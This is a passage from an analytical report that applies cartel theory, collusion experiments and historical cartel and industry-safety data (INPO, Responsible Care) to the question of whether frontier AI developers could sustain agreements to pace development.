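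In the middle range, the grim trigger works as it does in a cartel, since the threat to race is believable and racing would leave both firms worse off. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research favours pacing, because racing then brings less extra growth. Patience also favours pacing if the danger increases as the firms move further ahead of safety research. The model includes only the firms' own losses in a disaster, so developers that also care about the public would find pacing easier to sustain.

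### A decisive lead or a known end

The threat of punishment deters defection only if firms expect to interact again. If they know which period will be the last, each will defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since all of them will defect in the last period anyway, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

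An uncertain end is less damaging. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) gives the threshold under price competition as (1 − 1/*n*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance in each period that the market ends, and δ now reflects only the interest rate. At an interest rate of 2.5 per cent a quarter, up to 41 firms can cooperate if there is no chance of the market ending, but only 8 can if that chance is 10 per cent each quarter. With a 25 per cent chance only 3 can cooperate, and with a 50 per cent chance not even 2 can. At any interest rate, cooperation requires *q* to be below 1/*n*, so a small group can tolerate more uncertainty than a large one.

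Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same formula for two firms when *q* is the chance that one of them makes an innovation drastic enough to drive out the other. In their model, cheating on the agreement does not change a firm's chance of making that innovation. But a developer may break a pacing agreement because it hopes to gain a decisive lead.

Suppose that defection gives a developer the whole industry's profit for one period and then a chance *q* of keeping it forever. The threshold for δ is again (1 − 1/*n*)/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 20 per cent, three developers need a δ of 0.83, and five or more can't keep the agreement at any δ. More patience doesn't help them, because a patient developer also puts a high value on the permanent lead, and it weighs a certain 1/*n* of the industry's profit against a chance *q* of all of it.

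In a game used to study AI races, a large final prize has a similar effect. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a safe choice moves a player one step and an unsafe choice moves them one and a half. Each round has a prize of 4, and the race as a whole has a prize of 100. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game with the same steps and stopping rule to more than two companies. Companies tied for the lead split the final prize.

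The temptation to defect is stronger in a larger group. If the prize is 100 and is split equally in a tie, winning alone is worth an extra 50 to one of two tied companies and an extra 90 to one of ten. A company that pulls ahead in round five or later has a 20 per cent chance of winning before anyone can respond. That chance is worth 10 with two companies and 18 with ten, before subtracting for the risk of a setback from unsafe development. Both amounts are several times the prize for a single round.

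A lead can weaken the threat of punishment even if it doesn't end the contest. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss industries such as paper, where rivals have to accept a large plant once a firm has built it. If plants never wear out and demand is constant, an agreement to limit capacity isn't feasible. Growing demand or plants that wear out can make one feasible, because firms then have to keep building. It is similarly hard to make a developer give up a capability it has already trained, but its model may be out of date within months. The comparison therefore favours agreements if leads are short-lived.

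The same report considers collusion over research and development very unlikely, because research is hard to observe, takes a long time, and has uncertain results. This is a serious objection to pacing agreements, which limit research and development. But the report is about tacit collusion, in which firms don't communicate. Developers with an open agreement could define violations and let outsiders check for them.

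### Growth and temporary booms

Growth makes future cooperation more valuable. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if profits grow at rate *g* per period and the number of firms stays fixed, the usual threshold is divided by 1 + *g*. At 20 per cent growth per period, it falls from 0.67 to 0.56 for three firms and from 0.90 to 0.75 for ten. Growth can also offset the risk that the market will end. Growth of 25 per cent per period exactly offsets a 20 per cent chance of the market ending in each period.

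European competition authorities have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion instead. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest this is because growing markets attract new firms. Both effects are plausible in AI, but the favourable one depends on high barriers to entry.

A temporary boom makes defection more tempting. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed out in 1986 that a firm gains most by cheating when demand is unusually high, while the punishment comes later, when demand has probably returned to normal. If current profits are 50 per cent above expected future profits, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60 for two firms, from 0.67 to 0.75 for three and from 0.90 to 0.93 for ten. It rises further if firms know that a slump will follow.

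AI developers have a reason to protect the agreement if they expect demand to grow steadily, but a reason to break it if they expect a rush of orders to end within a few months. Cartels can respond to a boom by temporarily lowering their price, which reduces what a member gains by undercutting the others. Developers in a pacing agreement could similarly loosen the limit when releasing a new model is most profitable, but that may also be when the danger is greatest.

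### Unequal positions

In the price model, a member will defect unless it gets at least a share of 1 − δ of the joint profit. An agreement is therefore possible only if these minimum shares add up to no more than 1. If δ is 0.75, each developer needs at least a quarter of the profit, so an agreement can include at most four developers.

One impatient developer can make an agreement impossible. If two of three developers have a δ of 0.75, each needs a quarter of the total, which leaves half for the third. If the third has a δ below 0.5, perhaps because it is running out of money, it needs more than half, and no division will satisfy all three. Ivaldi and colleagues use a similar example to explain why competition authorities look for a "maverick" firm, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

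An agreement that freezes market shares gives its smallest member the strongest temptation to defect. A developer with 5 per cent of the profit needs a δ of at least 0.95 to keep to the agreement, the same as a member of a cartel of twenty equal firms, even if it has only three or four rivals. This assumes that the small developer could serve the whole market if it defected.

The leader may instead object because it has less to fear from competition. Suppose customers will pay up to 3 above cost for an ordinary model and up to 4 above cost for the leader's. If the agreement breaks down, the leader can still charge 1 above cost and take the whole market, while its rival earns nothing. Under an agreement to split customers equally, the leader therefore needs a δ of at least 0.67 to comply, instead of the usual 0.50. Giving the leader more of the customers lowers the threshold to 0.57 at best,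 because the rival must also have a reason to comply. A common limit is therefore harder to sustain than one that lets the leader keep part of its advantage, and both are harder to sustain than an agreement between equals.

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2002) studied collusion among firms with unequal production capacity. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that, in this case, firms can best sustain collusion by dividing the market in proportion to capacity. With that division, the critical discount factor is the largest firm's share of total capacity, provided that the other firms together could not serve the whole market. If the largest has 60 per cent, the threshold is 0.60, whether it has one rival or nine. The largest firm has the most to gain by cheating, and its rivals are too small to take away all its profit afterwards. If computing power limits how many customers a developer can serve, a group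 of three with one dominant member may find an agreement harder to keep than a more equal group of five.

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. The firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and then both slow down. Giving up the lead is worthwhile only if the leader expects its rival to slow down too. In one of their examples, a leader that waits for a rival that will never slow down gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to race forever and accept the risk.

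### Why cooperation may still fail

The folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, shows roughly that if players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure against the worst the others could do. Holding back can be such an outcome, but so can a milder limit, an unequal division of the gains or a permanent race. If a developer expects all the others to race whatever it does, and racing is the best response to that, it will race however patient it is.

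A δ above the threshold therefore means only that an agreement could last if every member expected the others to keep it. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economic theory doesn't predict which of the possible outcomes firms will choose. They think a large group will find it harder to settle on one, particularly if its members differ, but note that there is little research on this.

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and present a second model, in which a firm that stops developing can't start again.

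If two rival firms are rational, each knows the other is, and each sees at once when the other stops developing, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, each would stop if its rival did, so either can stop first and rely on the other to follow. A footnote extends the argument to any number of firms, so a larger group doesn't prevent coordination under these conditions.

The result changes when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. At a middle level of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh show this only for two firms, but the chance that at least one rival will never stop grows with the size of the group. If a developer is 95 per cent sure that each rival is willing to stop, independently of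 the others, it can be 90 per cent sure that both rivals are willing in a group of three, but only 63 per cent sure that all nine are willing in a group of ten.

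## What market experiments found with two, four and more firms

The formulas show when a group could keep an agreement, but not whether people would. Economists test this by having volunteers, usually students, run imaginary firms. Each player chooses a price or a quantity in every round and is paid at the end in proportion to their firm's profit. Experimenters can then compare groups of different sizes in otherwise similar markets, which is rarely possible with real industries.

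### Firms that cannot talk

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler ran a market experiment with two, three, four and five firms in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004). The firms competed on quantity and could not communicate. The results were compared with the Nash equilibrium, in which each firm earns the most it can given what the others produce. Pairs of firms showed some collusion, groups of three came close to the equilibrium, and groups of four or five never colluded.

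Results were similar when firms competed on price. Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy (2000) matched players with rivals at random, which left little opportunity to punish a rival. Pairs still competed less than groups of three or four, so fear of retaliation can't be the only reason. A simpler reason is that a high price wins customers only if every rival also charges a high price, which is more likely with one rival than with three. In *24*, an experiment with two, three and four identical firms whose unit costs rise with output, larger groups again colluded less and charged lower prices.

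Hanaki and Masiliūnas report that Horstmann and colleagues (2018) pooled the published results and found more tacit collusion with two firms than with three or four. The gap varies a great deal between experiments. In the price experiment in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), silent pairs sold at an average price of 50 out of a possible 100, and silent groups of four sold at 6. In the standard quantity markets that Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran, pairs earned 340 a round and groups of four earned 230, although pairs and groups of four alike would have earned 386 at the Nash equilibrium.

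Most of these experiments last between 20 and 50 rounds, so larger groups may not have had time to learn to cooperate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, gave six pairs and six groups of four 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Three of the pairs settled on full restraint and the other three stayed near the Nash equilibrium. No group of four became permanently collusive, though one came close near round 800 before falling back. Over the last 400 rounds, pairs earned 93 per cent of what full restraint would have earned them, and groups of four earned 36 per cent. An earlier experiment of the same length had found that groups of three also drifted towards collusion. Together, the two studies put the limit for firms that cannot communicate between three and four, even when they have plenty of time.

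Players in the 1,200-round experiment could see which firm was earning most. Copying that firm makes a market more competitive, because the firm that sells most also earns most as long as the price is above cost. If the others copy it, total output rises and every firm's profit falls.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, tested how information about rivals affects competition, using 96 people in 24 groups of four. Half the groups saw only their rivals' average choice, while the other half also saw each rival's choice and profit. Under quantity competition, the extra information raised average output from 74.7 to 83.4. The Nash equilibrium was 74.5, and full restraint would have been 49.7. About half the choices in the better-informed groups were within 10 per cent of what a player copying the most successful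 firm would have chosen. Under price competition, the extra information made no significant difference. No group came near collusion.

This result goes against the usual view that cartels need to see what each member is doing to catch cheats. Huck and colleagues also mention a real market that fits the usual view, in which Danish concrete prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent after the competition authority published individual firms' prices in 1993. Perhaps firms that already have an understanding use such information to enforce it, while firms without one mainly learn who is profiting by not holding back. If so, publishing details of each AI developer's progress could help prevent a race when developers have an agreement but encourage one when they don't.

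### Numbers or incentives?

Adding a firm to a market usually changes what every firm gains by holding back or cheating, as the thresholds for δ showed. Hanaki and Masiliūnas tried to separate the effect of group size from the effect of these incentives in an experiment with 360 people, who played 20 rounds without communicating. In the standard markets, pairs produced 1.02 times the Nash output on average and groups of four produced 1.30 times. In the markets where incentives were the same for every group size, the ratio was 0.98 for pairs, 0.99 for groups of three and 1.00 for groups of four, and profits did not differ significantly either.

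Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the usual advantage of small groups comes mainly from incentives, or from how obvious the cooperative choice is, rather than from the number of firms itself. In the markets with equal incentives, the experimenters labelled the possible outputs from 0 to 16, in ascending order for half the players and in descending order for the rest. Many players chose 10 because it is a round number, though it meant a high output under one labelling and a low output under the other. The labels affected the average result more than the number of firms did.

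Their data on four-firm markets support the point about presentation. Both designs used the same profit formula, but groups produced 1.30 times the Nash output in the standard design and 1.00 times in the other. The main difference was the range of choices, which was 0 to 50 in the standard design and 8 to 24 in the other. Four firms may therefore do poorly in standard experiments partly because the wide range of choices leaves them room to overproduce.

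However, no group size in the equal-incentive markets held back much on average. The experiment shows that pairs lose their advantage when their incentives are no better than those of larger groups, but it doesn't show that four firms can cooperate. Individuals in pairs still chose close to full restraint more often, in 5.8 of 20 rounds compared with 3.0 in groups of four. They also made more very high choices, so the averages were the same.

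Research on shared benefits supports the same conclusion. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Walker in which people contributed less to a common fund in groups of 10 than in groups of 4. The difference disappeared when each contribution brought every member the same return regardless of group size. A new AI developer usually changes the incentives, but the result suggests that an agreement could hold with more members if it reduced what each gained by defecting.

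### Firms that can talk

Frontier developers talk to one another, so experiments with communication are a better guide to what they might achieve. In Fonseca and Normann's price experiment, 168 students played firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each group sold to 300 simulated buyers, who would each pay up to 100, and the firm with the lowest price took every sale. The groups played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each, when they could make non-binding agreements.

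*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a similar comparison under quantity competition, with 180 people in 48 markets of two, four or six firms. Firms could chat in half the markets. The table shows what the firms in a market earned together, as a percentage of the most they could have earned.

| Firms | Price competition, silent | Price competition, talking | Quantity competition, silent | Quantity competition, talking |
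|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 92 | 99 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 63 | 97 |
| 6 | 3 | 65 | 40 | 94 |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | not tested | not tested |

Talking raised profits at every group size in both experiments. Under price competition, groups of four gained most, at 75 points, compared with 43 for pairs, 63 for groups of six and 54 for groups of eight. Pairs had less to gain because they already did fairly well without talking, while the largest groups had trouble cooperating even when they could talk. It is less certain that groups of four benefit most. The gains for groups of six and eight did not differ significantly from those for pairs, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between groups of four and pairs about once in 18 experiments.

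When firms competed on quantity, letting them talk to each other almost removed the disadvantage of larger groups, and total output no longer differed significantly with the number of firms. The number of firms could still have had an effect that went undetected, because only six of the markets where firms could talk had six firms. Three of those six markets produced over 10 per cent more than the ideal output, which no market with fewer firms did when they could talk.

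Fonseca and colleagues suggest that large groups did better under quantity competition because a firm that cheats takes only part of the other firms' profit, which makes it easier for them to keep cooperating. Talking should therefore help a large group of AI developers more if a defector takes only some of their customers than if it takes nearly all of them.

Firms in the price experiment also behaved very differently from what the thresholds predict. After round 20, each round had a five-in-six chance of leading to another, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.83. Four firms need a δ of only 0.75 to sustain a high price, so they could have done so without talking, but they sold at 6. Eight firms need 0.875, so no agreement among them should have lasted, yet their price averaged 55 when they could talk, although it was falling and averaged 39 in the last five rounds.

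Agreements to charge the full price of 100 broke down more often among six or eight firms than among two or four. Once the price had fallen below 99, larger groups were also less likely to recover. The table gives the chances of breakdown and recovery from one round to the next when firms could talk.

| Firms | Full price slips | Low price returns to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 4 | 5% | 9% |
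| 6 | 15% | 4% |
| 8 | 22% | 1% |

Players used the chat to settle disputes as well as to agree on a price. Fonseca and Normann counted 19 clear cases in which somebody broke an agreement to charge 100. In eight of them, the group kept the price from falling below 99 in the next round, sometimes after an apology. One eight-player group kept the full price for twelve rounds before a member undercut it. The others threatened to cut their prices to almost nothing but could not agree to do it, and more members began to cheat. Two members carried out the threat three rounds later, but it had no effect, and the group never recovered.

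Talking can also affect prices after it stops. In six further markets of four firms, players talked first and then played in silence. Their average price in the silent part was 67, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Repetition doesn't explain this, because groups that played both parts in silence averaged 3 in the first and 6 in the second. But the price drifted down once the talking stopped, so an early understanding may need renewing.

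### From students to AI developers

The experiments that allowed communication are fairly encouraging for the three companies planning a joint standards body, or the four whose heads endorsed a slowdown. The result that four firms are too many applies to firms that cannot communicate. When firms can communicate, four may do nearly as well as two, at least for a few dozen rounds, but agreements among eight look much more fragile.

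But the kind of communication matters. In these experiments, every member could question every other member before each decision. Public statements by company heads are closer to the price announcements that Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal studied in 2016. According to Fonseca and colleagues, full communication in that experiment led to prices close to the monopoly level, while announcements had only a moderate effect, and only with two firms. A developer's public statement that it would slow down if others did may therefore achieve much less than a regular meeting would, though competition law may restrict such meetings.

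The low stakes in these experiments are probably a more serious limitation than the use of students. Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014) ran quantity markets with both students and managers. Managers restricted output more than students when they could send only prepared messages, but the two groups did not differ when they could write freely. Players in the two chat experiments earned about £14 or €15 on average, so someone who trusted a cheat lost little money. A developer that wrongly trusts a rival could lose its place at the frontier, which gives it a stronger reason to be suspicious. But it also has more to lose if cooperation ends, so higher stakes may not make agreements harder overall.

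The firms in these experiments were identical, which made it easy to decide what to agree on. In 14 of the 24 price markets where silent play came first, every firm charged 100 in the first round of talking. Under quantity competition, players had to work out the best output, which was about 8, and the less successful groups of six often discussed figures such as 7 or 10. AI developers have no obvious number to settle on. They would have to decide how to measure capability and how much of it is too much, and a limit that suits the leader may not suit a company that trails it.

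The players also saw what each rival had done as soon as the round ended, and no new firm could enter the market. Both conditions favour cooperation, and a pacing agreement may have neither. But the players faced no common danger, so the experiments could understate how willing developers are to hold back.

In both chat experiments, the experimenters decided which groups could talk. Real firms make that choice themselves, and where talking is illegal they must weigh the gain against a possible fine. Fonseca and Normann calculated what would happen in their markets if talking carried an expected fine equal to half the maximum profit. Groups of four would have found talking worthwhile most often, because pairs could already earn a good deal without it. Records of cartels may therefore contain few pairs of firms even if pairs find it easiest to collude.

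## What cartels and industry safety programmes show about group size

Members of a real cartel choose their own partners and can lose far more than the students in an experiment. Hay and Kelley's *An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies* (1974) covers 65 US cases. Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) compares those figures with the results of other studies, including Richard Posner's survey of 989 cases that the US Department of Justice brought between 1890 and 1969. Their *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), a draft of an article published in 2011, covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990.

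| Sample | Average number of members | Fewer than ten members | Trade association involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 US cases | 7.25 | 79% | 29% |
| 989 US cases, 1890–1969 | 29.1 | 64% | 44% |
| 81 international cartels | 7.4 | not given | 31% |

The first average leaves out four cases with 50 or more firms. A few very large conspiracies raise the second average, and Posner's median was between six and ten. A typical known cartel therefore has about seven members. That is more than the three companies planning a joint AI standards body, and close to the eight frontier developers in a generous count.

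These averages do not show that seven firms collude more easily than seventy. Testing that would require comparing industries that had cartels with industries that did not.

### Membership and duration

Many cartels collapse within a year, while others last for decades. In one sample of 81 international cartels, durations ranged from one year to 29 and averaged 8.1 years. Averages in earlier samples were between 3.7 and 10 years.

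Levenstein and Suslow tested whether larger cartels break up sooner, as one would expect since each member's share of the profit shrinks as the group grows. They estimated how much each feature of a cartel changed its risk of breaking up in a given year. They separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that ended on their own, through cheating, competition from outsiders or a member's voluntary confession. Each additional member multiplied the risk of a cartel ending on its own by 0.94, which was not statistically different from no effect. They also found no cut-off in the number of members, although the game theorist Reinhard Selten had argued that the line between few and many falls at about five firms.

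This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only 32 cartels in the analysis ended on their own. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the effect of each additional member on a cartel's yearly risk of ending this way could plausibly be anywhere from a 17 per cent decrease to a 6 per cent increase. With a 6 per cent increase per member, a cartel of ten would have about one and a half times the yearly risk of a cartel of three.

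In some studies, larger cartels lasted longer than smaller ones. In Posner's sample, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. With 79 cartels in the first group and 28 in the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. In Andrew Dick's study of legal American export cartels, duration increased with the number of firms, and the increase was statistically significant. Hay and Kelley could not test the question properly, because too few of the conspiracies in their sample were large.

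Levenstein and Suslow also gathered 19 industry case studies, and a selection shows how loosely size and duration are connected.

| Industry | Members | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rayon | 2 | 8 |
| Railways, US Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 |
| Cement, South Africa | 4 | 40 |
| Railways, US South | 15 | 5 |
| Electrical equipment, US | 40 | 8 |
| Beer, Sweden | 23–193 | 29 |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 |

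Agreements among three or four Midwestern railways lasted about a third as long as those among fifteen Southern railways, possibly because the Southern lines were less connected and so competed less directly. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894 that had better means of control. Another cartel, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years. The historian Torbjörn Lundqvist attributes its success to lessons from the earlier failures and to a stronger industry association.

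Duration is only a rough measure of success. An American beer cartel of the 1930s, with more than 500 members, lasted nine years but had a price war in every year studied. A safety agreement could likewise continue on paper after it had stopped affecting its members' behaviour.

### How large cartels hold together

An industry association or a national government helped to run every recent international cartel with more than about half a dozen firms. An association gives members a place to meet, collects their sales figures and settles disputes, so that each firm does not have to deal separately with all the others. In the sample of 81 cartels, an association's active involvement reduced a cartel's yearly risk of breaking up on its own by 78 per cent. It also made the authorities two and a half times as likely to end the cartel, probably because it left more written evidence. For a lawful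 safety agreement, an association would reduce the risk of a breakup without making the authorities more likely to end the agreement.

A third of the 81 cartels had a compensation scheme, and those cartels were 86 per cent less likely to break up on their own in a given year. In the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less. Overselling therefore brought little lasting gain, and an honest mistake in forecasting demand did not have to start a price war. The schemes may not explain the whole difference, since members who already trusted one another would have found it easier to set one up.

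Every one of the 81 cartels held face-to-face meetings, which fits the laboratory finding that groups of four or more need to talk.

The data also support the theory that impatient members make an agreement less stable. A cartel was 3.4 times as likely to break up on its own in a year when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Market interest rates had no measurable effect. Levenstein and Suslow drew the same contrast in a later paper, where they treated financial weakness as making a particular firm less patient.

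### What ends a cartel

The table shows what finally ended each of the 81 cartels, in the judgment of Levenstein and Suslow.

| Main cause | Cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation following from another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint to the authorities | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other investigation, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| Member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
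| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Authorities contributed to 66 of the 81 endings, as expected in a sample of convicted cartels. Cheating was much more common than the six cases suggest, but most cartels tolerated a little of it.

When cartels had less to fear from the law, disagreement and outsiders mattered more. In the 19 case studies, new competitors ended just over a third of the agreements and failed bargaining ended about a quarter, while cheating ended fewer than a tenth. When costs or demand change, members have to renegotiate who gets what. More recently, members of the wax cartel could not agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg in February 2005, and Shell applied to the European Commission for leniency the next month. A pacing agreement would need similar renegotiation whenever a member made an unexpected advance.

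Leniency programmes make such quarrels more dangerous for a cartel. Under the US Department of Justice's 1993 policy, the first member to confess before an investigation starts escapes fines and prison terms, though its customers can still sue for damages. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Commission introduced a programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

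A leniency programme lets a firm break a cartel agreement and confess at the same time, when it would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet about leaving. Each remaining member also has to worry that another will confess first. If each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of confessing this year, the chance that at least one of them does is 5 per cent in a cartel of two, 14 per cent in a cartel of four and 37 per cent in a cartel of ten.

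Even a cartel of two firms is vulnerable to defection. When the French company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over a vitamins cartel, it confessed to fixing the price of methionine, where a large outsider had already made the cartel ineffective. It kept silent about methylglucamine, a market that it and Merck controlled completely. Merck obtained leniency in the methylglucamine case, and the European Commission fined Rhône-Poulenc.

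Amnesty works by exposing secret agreements, so it poses little threat to a safety agreement that is public and legal. Developers that secretly agreed to slow down would have the same incentive to confess first as the members of any cartel.

### The cartels missing from the records

Most samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught. Two or three firms may be able to keep prices high by watching one another, without an agreement that authorities could discover, so the samples miss some of the greatest successes of small groups. They also miss some of the worst failures of large groups, because thirty firms may try to form a cartel and give up within weeks, and authorities are unlikely to hear of it. Both omissions may make the advantage of small groups look smaller than it is.

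A third bias affects the average number of members. Large cartels may be easier to catch because more people know about them and they use trade associations. Levenstein and Suslow found that size had no significant effect on the risk that authorities would end a cartel. However, the authorities eventually convicted all 81 cartels in the study, so the finding compares cartels caught early with cartels caught late and excludes those that were never caught.

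Legal cartels offer a partial check. Under an Act of 1956, British firms registered their restrictive agreements with the government. George Symeonidis compared 71 British industries that had registered cartels with 80 that were competitive. Cartels were more common in industries where sales were concentrated in fewer firms, but beyond a certain level of concentration they became less common. Levenstein and Suslow report two possible explanations for the decline. The few firms in a highly concentrated industry may be too unequal to agree, or they may not need a formal agreement. Registration removes the bias of studying only the cartels that authorities caught, but the register leaves out firms that never made an agreement.

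The rising part of Symeonidis's curve is some of the better evidence that small numbers help collusion. Erickson's *Price Fixing Under the Sherman Act* goes further, concluding from two American conspiracies that the number of firms was of overriding importance in making conspiracy possible. Dick's export cartels are again evidence against this, since they were more likely to form where concentration was low. But those firms had an antitrust exemption and could organise openly, which may have made large numbers less of an obstacle.

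Small numbers may therefore help firms reach an agreement but do little to make it last. Large groups that cannot organise tend to fail before anyone can study them, so those that remain to be studied have found a way to cope with their size.

Leaving rivals out to keep the group small can also make an agreement end sooner. Dick and two other researchers found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market. An AI agreement would face the same trade-off if it excluded a strong but reluctant developer.

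### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

Firms form price cartels to make money, but a few industries have also tried to make their members safer. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the first major accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. In response, the companies that ran the country's reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes an industry with poor safety practices before the accident and argues that INPO became a major force in improving them. The utilities were "hostages" because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. A careful company therefore had a strong interest in how a careless one behaved.

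INPO held dozens of utilities together through four kinds of pressure. Inspections showed which plants were falling behind, and executives at other companies could then press the laggards to improve. Insurance attached a financial cost to poor performance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, backed INPO with legal powers that a private association lacked. Without inspections, executives would have had little evidence for pressing the laggards, and utilities might have found it easy to ignore inspections that carried no consequences.

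The division of labour with the regulator also helped. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that Rees identified four themes in the main recommendations a presidential commission made after the accident: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism. These concern how people run a plant more than how engineers design it. The federal regulator had long believed that it should regulate plants and leave their management to the owners, so an industry body could work on problems that the regulator was reluctant to address.

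It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter standards from both federal officials and the industry. No comparable group of American reactor owners stayed outside INPO, so nobody can observe how its members would have done without it.

The utilities also had less reason to defect than AI developers do. Most served customers in their own areas, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to a rival. Utilities could share what they learned about safety without giving up a competitive advantage.

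### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Chemical companies had a similar problem with public trust, and their American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 in response (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). The programme aimed to reduce accidents and pollution, make the industry more credible and involve local communities in decisions (Cunningham 1994, *Policing Pollution*). By 1998 the association had 197 members, which made about 90 per cent of US basic chemicals.

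Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes emerged in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. She also noted that a company could get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

Lenox identifies free riding by outsiders as one of three difficulties for such programmes. Another is adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. The third is moral hazard, in which a company relaxes its efforts once it has the label. In the last two cases, a member can damage the programme's reputation while benefiting from it.

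Responsible Care began without explicit sanctions for members that did not follow its codes. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members did not improve their environmental performance faster than non-members. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Later estimates for toxic air pollution were no more favourable, and in several of them members' plants became 7 to 9 per cent more polluting relative to similar non-members' plants.

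The comparison with non-members matters because the whole industry was becoming cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Someone who looked only at members before and after 1989 might have credited the programme with an improvement that was happening anyway. The evidence for INPO does not include a comparison with non-members.

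The industry's defenders replied in the same article that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme was mandatory and included third-party checks. King and Lenox had studied the earlier version of the programme, so their result does not show whether the changes worked. Critics had blamed the programme's weakness on its lack of outside checks and penalties, and the changes did add outside checks.

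### Few members or strong institutions?

The table sets the two safety programmes beside the least and most durable small cartels among the examples above.

| | Members | Inspection | Sanctions | Exposure to one member's accident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Dozens | Yes | Peer pressure, insurance, regulator behind it | Very high | Safety improved, though INPO's share is uncertain |
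| Responsible Care at first | Nearly 200 by 1998 | No required outside checks | None explicit | Shared damage to reputation | Members improved no faster than others |
| Midwestern railways | 3–4 | Not compared here | Not compared here | Not relevant | Agreements lasted 1.7 years on average |
| South African cement | 4 | Not compared here | Not compared here | Not relevant | Agreement lasted 40 years |

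INPO differed from Responsible Care in every column, including size, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Nearly 200 chemical companies may have been too many for peer pressure to work, whereas a few dozen utility executives could know one another. Exposure was also less concentrated in chemicals, because companies make many different products and an accident at one plant need not cast doubt on every other plant the way a reactor accident does.

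Still, INPO had several times as many members as any reasonable count of frontier developers. If it deserves even part of the credit that Rees gives it, a safety agreement can work without a very small membership. The Midwestern railways show that having only three or four members does not guarantee success. In these cases, institutions explain success and failure better than group size does, though a small group probably makes the institutions easier to build and the first agreement easier to reach.

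An accident at one frontier developer can hurt the others, as with the nuclear utilities, but the developers also compete for the same customers, as cartel members do. INPO is therefore a better guide to agreements on testing and incident reporting than to a pacing agreement. A developer that tests more thoroughly may lose little business if its rivals do the same, and inspectors can check whether they do. A developer that delays a model gives up revenue that a rival can take, a risk no utility took by joining INPO.

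## How detection delay and false alarms limit an agreement

The thresholds for δ assumed that every member sees a defection as soon as it happens, but a developer that breaks a pacing agreement would probably hide it. Its rivals might take months to find out, and they might accuse an innocent developer. Both problems get worse as the group grows.

### Secret price cuts

The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the main weakness of collusion is secret cheating. He assumed that firms want to collude and spent most of the article on how they could police an agreement. Once the other firms discover a secret price cut, they can match it, and the firm that cheated stops gaining from it.

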